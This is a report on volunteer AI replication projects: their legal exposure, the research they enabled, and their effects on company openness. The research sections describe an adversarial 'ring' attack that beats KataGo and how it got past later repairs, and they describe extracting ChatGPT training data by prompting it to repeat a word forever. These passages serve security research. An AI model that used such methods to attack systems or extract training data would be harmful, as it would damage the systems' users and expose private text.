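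### Who is responsible when nobody is in charge

EU law places most duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to Freshfields, the provider in a collaboration is usually the coordinator but can be the collaboration itself. Uploading the model to somebody else's website doesn't make the website the provider.

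For a collaboration like BigScience, regulators would probably focus on Hugging Face, which came closest to running it, rather than on the hundreds of people who found datasets or tested tokenizers. For Covenant-72B, the obvious provider is the company Covenant AI, even though strangers supplied the computing. EleutherAI in 2021 would be a harder case because it had no legal entity and each model had its own small team. However, its models were too small to meet the usual threshold.

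A true volunteer project might be exempt from these duties. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that the Act doesn't cover development outside commercial activity, or much of the work done purely for research. It is less clear whether the Act covers a project when a cloud company donates the machines because it hopes to sell access to the finished model. The maximum fine of €15 million, several times EleutherAI's annual revenue, could ruin a group that the Act does cover.

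Under these rules, people who modify a model become providers only if they use more than a third of its original training compute. Kilcher's retraining of GPT-J would have used far less, so he would have had no duties under them, although other laws might apply to what his bots posted. San Francisco took a similar approach when it sued the people who ran the abusive websites.

BigScience tried to limit its participants' legal risk through the licence, which makes users accountable for what they generate and disclaims the contributors' liability for damages. The disclaimer may protect contributors against a company that accepted the terms, but it offers less protection against a victim of harassment, who never agreed to them.

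## What researchers learned from the open copies

With the open copies, researchers could play against a program millions of times, change numbers inside a network while it ran, and compare a model's output with its training text.

### An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

A Go program trained by self-play faces only one kind of opponent, so some of its weaknesses may never come up in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) looked for such weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

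The attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary tree search uses the player's own network to predict the opponent's.

The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. They could do this because the KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training run.

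The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the attacker's training.

The second attacker found a more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

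With 4,096 simulations a move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, yet it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to a program trained to attack it. Even with ten million simulations a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being better at Go overall.

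People can copy the strategy because it relies on a general shape rather than an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a quiet contest for territory, which suggests Shin won by ordinary play.

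Other players used rings to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's closed program FineArt. The attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Even these low rates are surprising, because amateurs can beat the attacker.

### Repairs that held only against old attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after more training against the repaired networks.

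Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines neighbouring points first, with a transformer. The table gives the win rates of ring attackers trained against each network. The result for December 2023 with more search comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

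| Defence | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
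| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences exactly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. But each defence made KataGo harder to beat without making it safe. Another attacker, using less than 5 per cent of the compute of the network from the nine-round defence, beat that network in 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

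Almost all the successful attacks used rings. The exception induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations but did worse when KataGo searched more. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer also said that almost all the successful attacks used rings, and advised against reading much into the differences between the attacks.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the network cut the attack's probability of success from 70 to 24 per cent. These were existing games, so the test doesn't show whether the network could withstand an attacker trained to beat it.

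Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on human games and the conventional one was still vulnerable. Human players rarely build such rings either, so a simpler possibility is that neither kind of training provides enough examples.

A complete repair may still be possible. Defending against a known attack takes little compute, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend faster ways of generating varied attacks. They ran their tests before KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026.

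### Future moves inside a Leela network

Leela Chess Zero normally searches many positions before it moves, but one of its networks has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess without any search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested whether this network works out future moves internally or relies only on patterns in the current position. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so the researchers could change its information about one square at a time.

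The researchers picked 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker Leela network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

The main experiment used activation patching. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the same move. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. If the network's probability for the winning move fell sharply, it had been using the information on that square.

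They measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the destination of the player's next move, such as h4 in the example, in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, patching the most important other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

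The researchers also found an attention head that carries this information back to the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and each head in this network has 4,096 links. The researchers cut only this head's link from the destination of the next move to the destination of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

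Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the destination of the player's next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent when the network had random weights. A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the patching results are stronger evidence.

These results apply to difficult puzzles with a single best line. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, usually capturing a sacrificed piece. The experiments followed only one line of play, so they couldn't show whether the network compares alternatives.

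### Later work on Leela, and answers it discards

Diogo Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network compares alternative lines of play. Using 609 puzzles, Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one promising line, and the network often switched to another. Probes also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though accuracy was low that far ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the same square, so the network seems to handle other positions differently.

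The network can find a winning move by looking ahead and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final move-choosing stage to its earlier layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. When they repeated the patching experiments on these puzzles, they found that the network was still looking ahead.

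Of these puzzles, 87 per cent required a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They adjusted the network's internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment did more than restore discarded answers. Across that set, it solved 519 puzzles that the original network had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved.

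The full engine can recover the discarded moves if it searches long enough. The finding matters more to people who use the network alone, or who conclude from a wrong answer that a network can't solve a problem.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied Leela's later BT4 network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated its layers with thousands of simpler features, some of which respond to recognisable things such as the squares a bishop can reach. In one position, the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the checkmate's lower probability to features that gave too much weight to defence, which fits Sandmann and colleagues' explanation. They also found that the network evaluates different candidate moves largely in parallel.

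Similar representations appear outside the Leela project. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an image generator that plays chess by drawing its move. Probes applied to the generator's internal numbers predicted the player's next move after the one drawn with a score of 47.1 per cent, compared with 41.4 for the best alternative source of information. The experiment used probes without intervention, so it doesn't show that the generator relies on this information.

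### How much text GPT-Neo memorised

To measure memorisation, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on. Carlini, Lee and colleagues used EleutherAI's models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) because the models' training data, the Pile, was public. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

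"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested how much text models could reproduce from the Pile, their training data, using a sample that overrepresented repeated passages. In this sample, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Longer prompts also increased the share that GPT-J reproduced, from 33 per cent with 50 tokens to 65 per cent with 450.

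A large model might complete some passages because they are predictable. To check this, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on other text. It completed about 6 per cent of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. From a random sample, they estimated that GPT-J had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile. An earlier study of GPT-2, done without access to its training data, had found only 600 memorised examples.

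Meta's OPT shows why researchers needed access to training data as well as weights. Its 66-billion-parameter version reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. Meta had removed duplicates from the training data, which may have reduced memorisation, but it had also changed the mixture of text. Carlini and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations without OPT's training set.

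Other researchers also used the open copies to study how language models memorise their training text. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) tested a filter that stops a model from writing any ten-token sequence that occurs at least ten times in its training text. It used GPT-Neo because the training sets of the other models it studied were private. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) used the smallest GPT-Neo, which memorises a lot but is small enough to study weight by weight. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) used GPT-Neo and Pythia alongside Meta's models, whose full training data was private. A survey, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), found that Pythia and GPT-Neo were the most commonly used models in this research.

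### Locating and editing facts in GPT-J

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" until it no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original internal values one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last token of the name did most to bring back the answer.

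The researchers then treated a weight matrix W in one of those layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers k represents the subject, and Wk is what the layer retrieves about it. To store a new fact v, they changed the matrix to

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which inputs the layer usually receives and keeps the change small for other subjects. The researchers called the method ROME and used it on OpenAI's GPT-2 and on GPT-J.

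ROME changes one fact at a time and fails when used for thousands. The group's next method, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the changes over several layers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 per cent of cases, and in 88.6 per cent when the researchers reworded the question. But it gave the right answer about similar, unedited subjects in only 73.7 per cent of cases, down from 83.5 before the edits.

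In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) also used GPT-J and found that the restoration experiment was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers that the experiment had identified as unimportant. A successful edit therefore does not prove that the model stores the fact in the edited layer, though the editing method can be useful even if its original explanation is wrong.

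### Pythia and the LM Evaluation Harness

By 2023 EleutherAI had stopped trying to copy GPT-3. It built the Pythia models to study training itself (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). There were 16 models, two in each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One set of eight was trained on the Pile and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. Within each set, all the models were trained on the same text in the same order, and EleutherAI published 154 versions of each model saved during training.

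Researchers could look up what text a model had been trained on before any saved version and test how its behaviour changed afterwards. Biderman and colleagues tested whether models memorise text seen late in training more than text seen early, and found that memorised passages were spread almost randomly through training. Moving sensitive text to the start would therefore not protect it. They also found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters answered questions about common terms better than questions about rare ones only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

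In another experiment, researchers took a version of the model saved late in training and repeated the rest of the training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced the model's gender bias on the tests they used. Without the saved versions, they would have had to repeat the whole training run.

Groups tested models in different ways, a problem that EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness solved by giving every model the same questions in the same format. For a multiple-choice question, it can pick the answer whose text the model assigns the highest probability. BigScience used the harness to compare designs for BLOOM, and Hugging Face used it for a public ranking of open models.

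A shared tool makes scores comparable but doesn't guarantee that they measure the right thing. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Hugging Face reported that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 48.8 per cent on the MMLU exam with the harness and 63.6 per cent with the exam's original code. The harness had scored the full text of each answer, while the original code compared only the letters A to D. Outsiders could find the cause of the difference because both programs were public. Meta had been unable to do the same for GPT-3's score on MultiRC.

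### Would these findings have come without volunteers?

Researchers were already working toward some of these findings without KataGo. While Wang and colleagues were attacking KataGo, another group attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, winning 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it used 800 simulations. Researchers could also have attacked Facebook's ELF OpenGo. But KataGo's published history made it easier to train an attacker, and outsiders could not have tried the ring attack on a private program or tested repairs to it.

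Without the volunteers' copy, the look-ahead finding would probably have been delayed by months rather than years. DeepMind published a chess transformer of similar design and strength in 2024, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that this model may look ahead too. Research on fact editing depended even less on volunteers, because Meng and colleagues developed ROME mainly on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had released. From May 2022, researchers who wanted a larger model could also use OPT.

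The case for volunteers is stronger for memorisation, but not decisive. Carlini and several colleagues worked at Google, which had already trained language models on C4, a public collection of web text. They repeated their tests on those models and on Google's T5, and found that larger T5 models memorised more, as larger GPT-Neo models did. But T5 was trained to fill in gaps in text, and its 3-billion-parameter version memorised only 3.5 per cent of the sequences repeated 100 times, compared with 53.6 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Without EleutherAI's models, researchers might for a while have thought memorisation was a much smaller problem.

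Pythia had no close substitute when it appeared, because companies seldom publish their training data in the order it was used or intermediate versions of their models. The LLM360 project released similar material in December 2023, eight months after Pythia, and the Allen Institute for AI followed with OLMo in February 2024. All three projects relied heavily on paid staff. Pythia is therefore good evidence that publishing data and intermediate versions is valuable, but weak evidence that volunteers had to do the work.

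Most of the findings that required only model weights probably came a few months earlier because of the volunteers. Their more distinctive contribution was the Pile, since Meta later released larger models without the full text used to train them.

### Do the findings hold for frontier models?

KataGo was the strongest public Go program, so the attack results apply directly to the frontier of Go AI. They show that a program can be very strong on average and still have a simple weakness, but they do not show that language models have a similar one.

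Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested memorisation directly on a commercial model in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text. One method was to tell it to repeat a single word forever, after which it sometimes began to output training text. They confirmed the passages by finding them in public collections, including the Pile. They could not test the relationship between size and memorisation, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data.

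In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers also found evidence of planning in a commercial language model. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that would end with one, and when the researchers suppressed the planned word, it wrote a different line. This resembles the look-ahead in Leela. However, the model was not Anthropic's strongest, and only Anthropic had the weights needed for the experiment. Sandmann and colleagues cite language models that discard correct answers in their late layers, but leave open whether this happens in mathematical reasoning.

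The large-scale fact-editing tests covered models of up to 20 billion parameters, far below the frontier. Outsiders can now try such edits on open-weight models close to the frontier, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. To repeat the GPT-Neo or Pythia studies at that level, they would also need the training data and, for the Pythia studies, the versions of the model saved during training.

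## How the replications changed companies and publication habits

Admirers credit the volunteer projects with pushing companies to open their models, while critics blame them for making companies more secretive or for speeding up a dangerous race. Because companies seldom explain fully why they publish or withhold something, the best evidence is the order of events, the reasons companies gave at the time, and companies' later use of the volunteers' data and software.

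### Did Leela Zero open up corporate Go programs?

Pascutto has said that teams at Google, Facebook and Tencent opened their Go programs after Leela Zero, while DeepMind did not. He made a similar point in *Message by Facebook AI group*, a thread that Althöfer (2018) started on the Go programmers' mailing list. Pascutto thanked Facebook for its data and wrote that the company had "soundly beaten some of their competition in this regard".

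He is right about the order of events. The repository dates below come from Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Leela Zero's code repository opens |
| 29 January 2018 | Minigo's repository opens |
| 2 May 2018 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo |
| 11 May 2018 | Tencent releases PhoenixGo |

All four projects responded to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017, so the later three might have appeared in the same order without Leela Zero.

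Minigo is the weakest evidence that the replications influenced companies. Its README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, calls it an "independent effort by Go enthusiasts" that used some of Google's resources, so it was only partly a Google program. It grew out of MuGo, Brian Lee's open version of the first AlphaGo. Its developers wanted readable code that others could learn from, and explicitly did not aim to build the strongest Go program. A project with those aims would have published its code anyway, and the README never mentions Leela Zero.

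Facebook paid attention to the volunteers. Tian and Zitnick thanked the Leela Zero team and hoped that ELF OpenGo would help "community initiatives like LeelaZero". But they named DeepMind's work as their inspiration and said they had planned an open-source program from the start. Facebook had also published ELF, the research platform on which ELF OpenGo runs, probably before Leela Zero existed. Tian and Zitnick date ELF's first release to June 2016, while Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) gives 2017.

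Engineers in WeChat's translation unit built PhoenixGo and trained it on the messaging service's spare servers, according to TechNode (2018). 李 and 路 report in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* that Leela Zero competed in the tournament PhoenixGo won in April, so the team had certainly come across it. BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* explains that the team wanted to help researchers who lacked such computing power, let players study the program's moves and give hobbyists a strong opponent. Those were also good reasons to run Leela Zero. But Tencent kept its other Go program, FineArt, closed.

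Leela Zero may have encouraged Facebook and Tencent to release their own Go programs by showing that people wanted an open one, but neither company said so. It did not persuade DeepMind, whose work it had copied, to release anything. Facebook and Tencent had less to lose than DeepMind because they were giving away versions of a rival's invention.

### Meta's reasons for releasing OPT-175B

Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022, three months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B and while BigScience was training BLOOM. Given this timing, the two projects could have influenced Meta.

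Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), gives mainly scientific reasons for releasing the model. It says that only a few rich laboratories had full access to models of this size, which limited research on bias, toxicity and other faults. The announcement mentions neither EleutherAI nor BigScience. The technical paper by Zhang and colleagues names both, first in a footnote on exceptions to this restricted access and later among "notable efforts" to open large models, but it does not say that either group prompted Meta's decision.

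Zhang and colleagues also argue that sharing OPT-175B would benefit the environment by saving others from repeating the work. They estimate that training the model caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, compared with 500 for GPT-3. Their estimate for OPT-175B about doubles when they include experiments and interruptions.

Meta had commercial interests too. The model's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Joelle Pineau of Meta acknowledged that many people inside the company wanted to use it commercially, according to BINUS's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022). Meta had also released language models before, including one with 13 billion parameters in 2021, so the idea of releasing one did not have to come from volunteers.

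EleutherAI's contribution to OPT itself is much easier to establish. Meta trained OPT, its copy of GPT-3, partly on EleutherAI's volunteer-built dataset, the Pile. The sections it used included Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles and Project Gutenberg.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper of 2020 disclosed more about how to build the model than the GPT-2 paper had, even though students had made two copies of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's papers did eventually become less informative, but the delay weakens the case that easy copying made the company more secretive.

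| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | Four | Eight, with the layers in each | Withheld |
| Training text | Method of collection | Five sources, with the size and weight of each | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Training settings | Incomplete | Batch size and learning rate for each model | Withheld |
| Hardware | Not stated | V100 GPUs in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
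| Weights | Released in stages over nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
| Main reasons for withholding | Misuse | Revenue, running costs and misuse | Competition and safety |

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in 2019, Solaiman and colleagues used replication as an argument for openness. They wrote that "security through obscurity" could no longer work because motivated people could replicate the results anyway. They cited both student projects, but they also relied on the lack of visible misuse and on research by OpenAI's partners.

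With GPT-3, OpenAI stopped releasing weights but still described the training in detail. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports, for example, that filtered Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mixture and that training used less than half of that collection. EleutherAI drew on the paper's learning rates for GPT-NeoX-20B, and competitors could use them too.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ended this practice. It says that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback, but gives "no further details" about the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI did report that it had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less, but nobody could use this to build a copy without the missing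 details.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, that the company was secretive about GPT-4 mainly because it did not want commercial rivals to replicate the model quickly. He said safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, quoted in Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI*, he said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

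OpenAI published less because it feared replication by other companies, not by volunteers. No volunteer group had the compute to copy GPT-4, even with complete instructions. Google did, and by March 2023 ChatGPT's success had given it a strong reason to try.

A company, DeepSeek, also prompted OpenAI's partial return to openness. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

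### From the chat server to companies and safety groups

EleutherAI's effect on careers is better documented. When Leahy left with Black to run the safety company Conjecture, he wrote in EleutherAI's second retrospective that the group had been "invaluable" for the skills and friendships he needed to do so. Leo Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI and has worked there on alignment and on understanding what happens inside language models.

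CarperAI began as a laboratory inside EleutherAI, as Phang and colleagues describe. The group that had set out to copy AlphaFold2 became OpenBioML, a meeting place for open-source programmers and biologists.

Some of these people would have entered AI without EleutherAI, especially after ChatGPT made the field popular. But EleutherAI gave newcomers experience with models that few universities could train, and Leahy's own account suggests that it influenced his path.

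### LAION and Stable Diffusion

LAION's work reached the public mainly through Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Researchers from LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. They trained it first on images with English captions from LAION-5B, then on a subset of images that a LAION program had rated as attractive.

Stable Diffusion uses a separate network to turn a written request into numbers that guide the picture. The first version used OpenAI's released CLIP model for this. In November 2022, Stability AI's version 2 replaced it with an OpenCLIP model that LAION had trained. LAION's members had also supplied the training data, which makes this the clearest example of a volunteer replication being used in a commercial product. EleutherAI played a smaller part, and lists Stable Diffusion among the projects that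 its members started or contributed to.

Stability AI first offered the model on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Stable Diffusion may also have changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI had kept a waiting list for its image generator, DALL-E 2, since April 2022. It dropped the list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, and credited better safety filters. Those may have been necessary, but a free rival gave OpenAI a good reason to hurry. The timing is stronger evidence of pressure than the Go programs' dates, because OpenAI had a product to sell and users now had an alternative.

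LAION was also hard to replace. Companies such as OpenAI and Google had private collections of hundreds of millions of captioned images, but a start-up would have had to build one. Stability AI might have paid for that work, but it probably would not have been finished in time for a release in the summer of 2022.

### Books3 and the lawsuits

The Pile also caused companies trouble because EleutherAI had included Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books from the file-sharing site Bibliotik, many of them still in copyright. The independent developer Shawn Presser assembled Books3 in 2020 to give people outside OpenAI something comparable to Books1 and Books2, two book collections used to train GPT-3. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI listed their sizes, 12 and 55 billion tokens, and said little more than that they came from the internet.

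EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX models on the Books3 collection. Meta used it for the first LLaMA, and Bloomberg used it for its financial model, BloombergGPT. Anthropic downloaded a copy in early 2021. Zhang and colleagues do not list Books3 among the parts of the Pile used for OPT.

In August 2023, the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the main site hosting Books3 to remove it. As with LAION-5B, the removal did not affect existing copies.

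Authors went to court. A group that included the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta in July 2023. Another, including the politician Mike Huckabee, sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI that October, but later dropped its claims against EleutherAI. The main American rulings came in June 2025:

- In the case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria found that training on the authors' books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. He said the authors had made the wrong arguments and that such training would be illegal in many other circumstances. His ruling covered only the 13 authors who had sued.
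- In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covered books from two other pirate libraries, not Books3.

Both judges accepted training as fair use on the facts before them. But EleutherAI had also helped distribute the books, and neither ruling makes it safe for a volunteer group to do that with a collection like Books3.

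The lawsuits probably made companies more secretive about data. Authors could sue Meta over Books3 because the LLaMA paper of February 2023 named it as a source. Meta's Llama 2 paper, published in July 2023, described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available sources. The first lawsuit had been filed less than two weeks earlier, so it can't fully explain the change, but any company could see the risk of publishing a list. Biderman later argued that the lawsuits had greatly reduced transparency without much changing which data companies used. If so, the volunteers' habit of documenting their sources indirectly discouraged companies from disclosing theirs.

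EleutherAI responded with the Common Pile, which it published with universities and companies in June 2025. The collection has 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents and program code. All of it is either in the public domain or under licences that allow anyone to use, change and share it. Collecting such text is slow, because the person who posted a page under an open licence may have had no right to grant it.

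To test the Common Pile, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and one on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had trained on similar amounts of text. This is good evidence that a useful model doesn't need pirated books, but the larger run took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's compute, so it doesn't show that open text would be enough for a frontier model.

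### Did open replication speed up a race?

The most serious charge against the volunteers is that they sped up AI development and so made it more dangerous. Critics argue that every additional group that can build a strong model gives the others a reason to hurry and to spend less time on safety, and that open projects make this worse by supplying competitors with data, software and trained people. EleutherAI's members replied that their models trailed the companies' models and so mainly widened access to abilities that already existed.

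The dates suggest that DeepMind, Huawei and Naver built their large language models in response to OpenAI's results rather than to volunteer replications. DeepMind finished Gopher before EleutherAI had released any model. Huawei and Naver announced GPT-3-class models in April and May 2021, when EleutherAI's largest public model had 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the software also went from companies to volunteers, since EleutherAI and BigScience both built on tools from Nvidia and Microsoft.

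Companies also used data that volunteers had collected, but they could have managed without it. Meta trained LLaMA partly on books from the Pile, but books of all kinds, including the out-of-copyright ones from Project Gutenberg, made up only 4.5 per cent of the training mixture. Most of the rest came from Common Crawl. Using the Pile saved Meta some work, perhaps weeks rather than years.

The claim that volunteers sped up an AI race is stronger for image generation. LAION's data helped a start-up release a generator close to the best of its time, and OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone soon afterwards. Volunteers probably sped up both the spread of the technology and commercial competition. But that is different from speeding up the most dangerous systems, which is what most people who worry about a race fear.

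There is also good evidence that the volunteers widened access. By late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions had requested OPT-175B, and Meta had approved 668, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Those approved still needed 16 V100 GPUs to run it. Anyone could download GPT-J without asking. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. EleutherAI counts more than 100 million downloads of its models, but the number of users must be far smaller because automated systems often download the same model many times.

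*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that releasing a model does not give everyone access, because many people lack the compute to modify or even load it. This weakens both the case for release and the case against it, since a model that few people can run helps outside research less and creates fewer new competitors.

Two possible effects are harder to measure. EleutherAI trained people who later worked for frontier companies, some on making models safer and some perhaps on making them more capable. Its releases also added to the publicity around GPT-3, which encouraged other companies to build similar models. Nobody has measured how much of that publicity came from EleutherAI, but OpenAI surely generated much more, especially after it launched ChatGPT.
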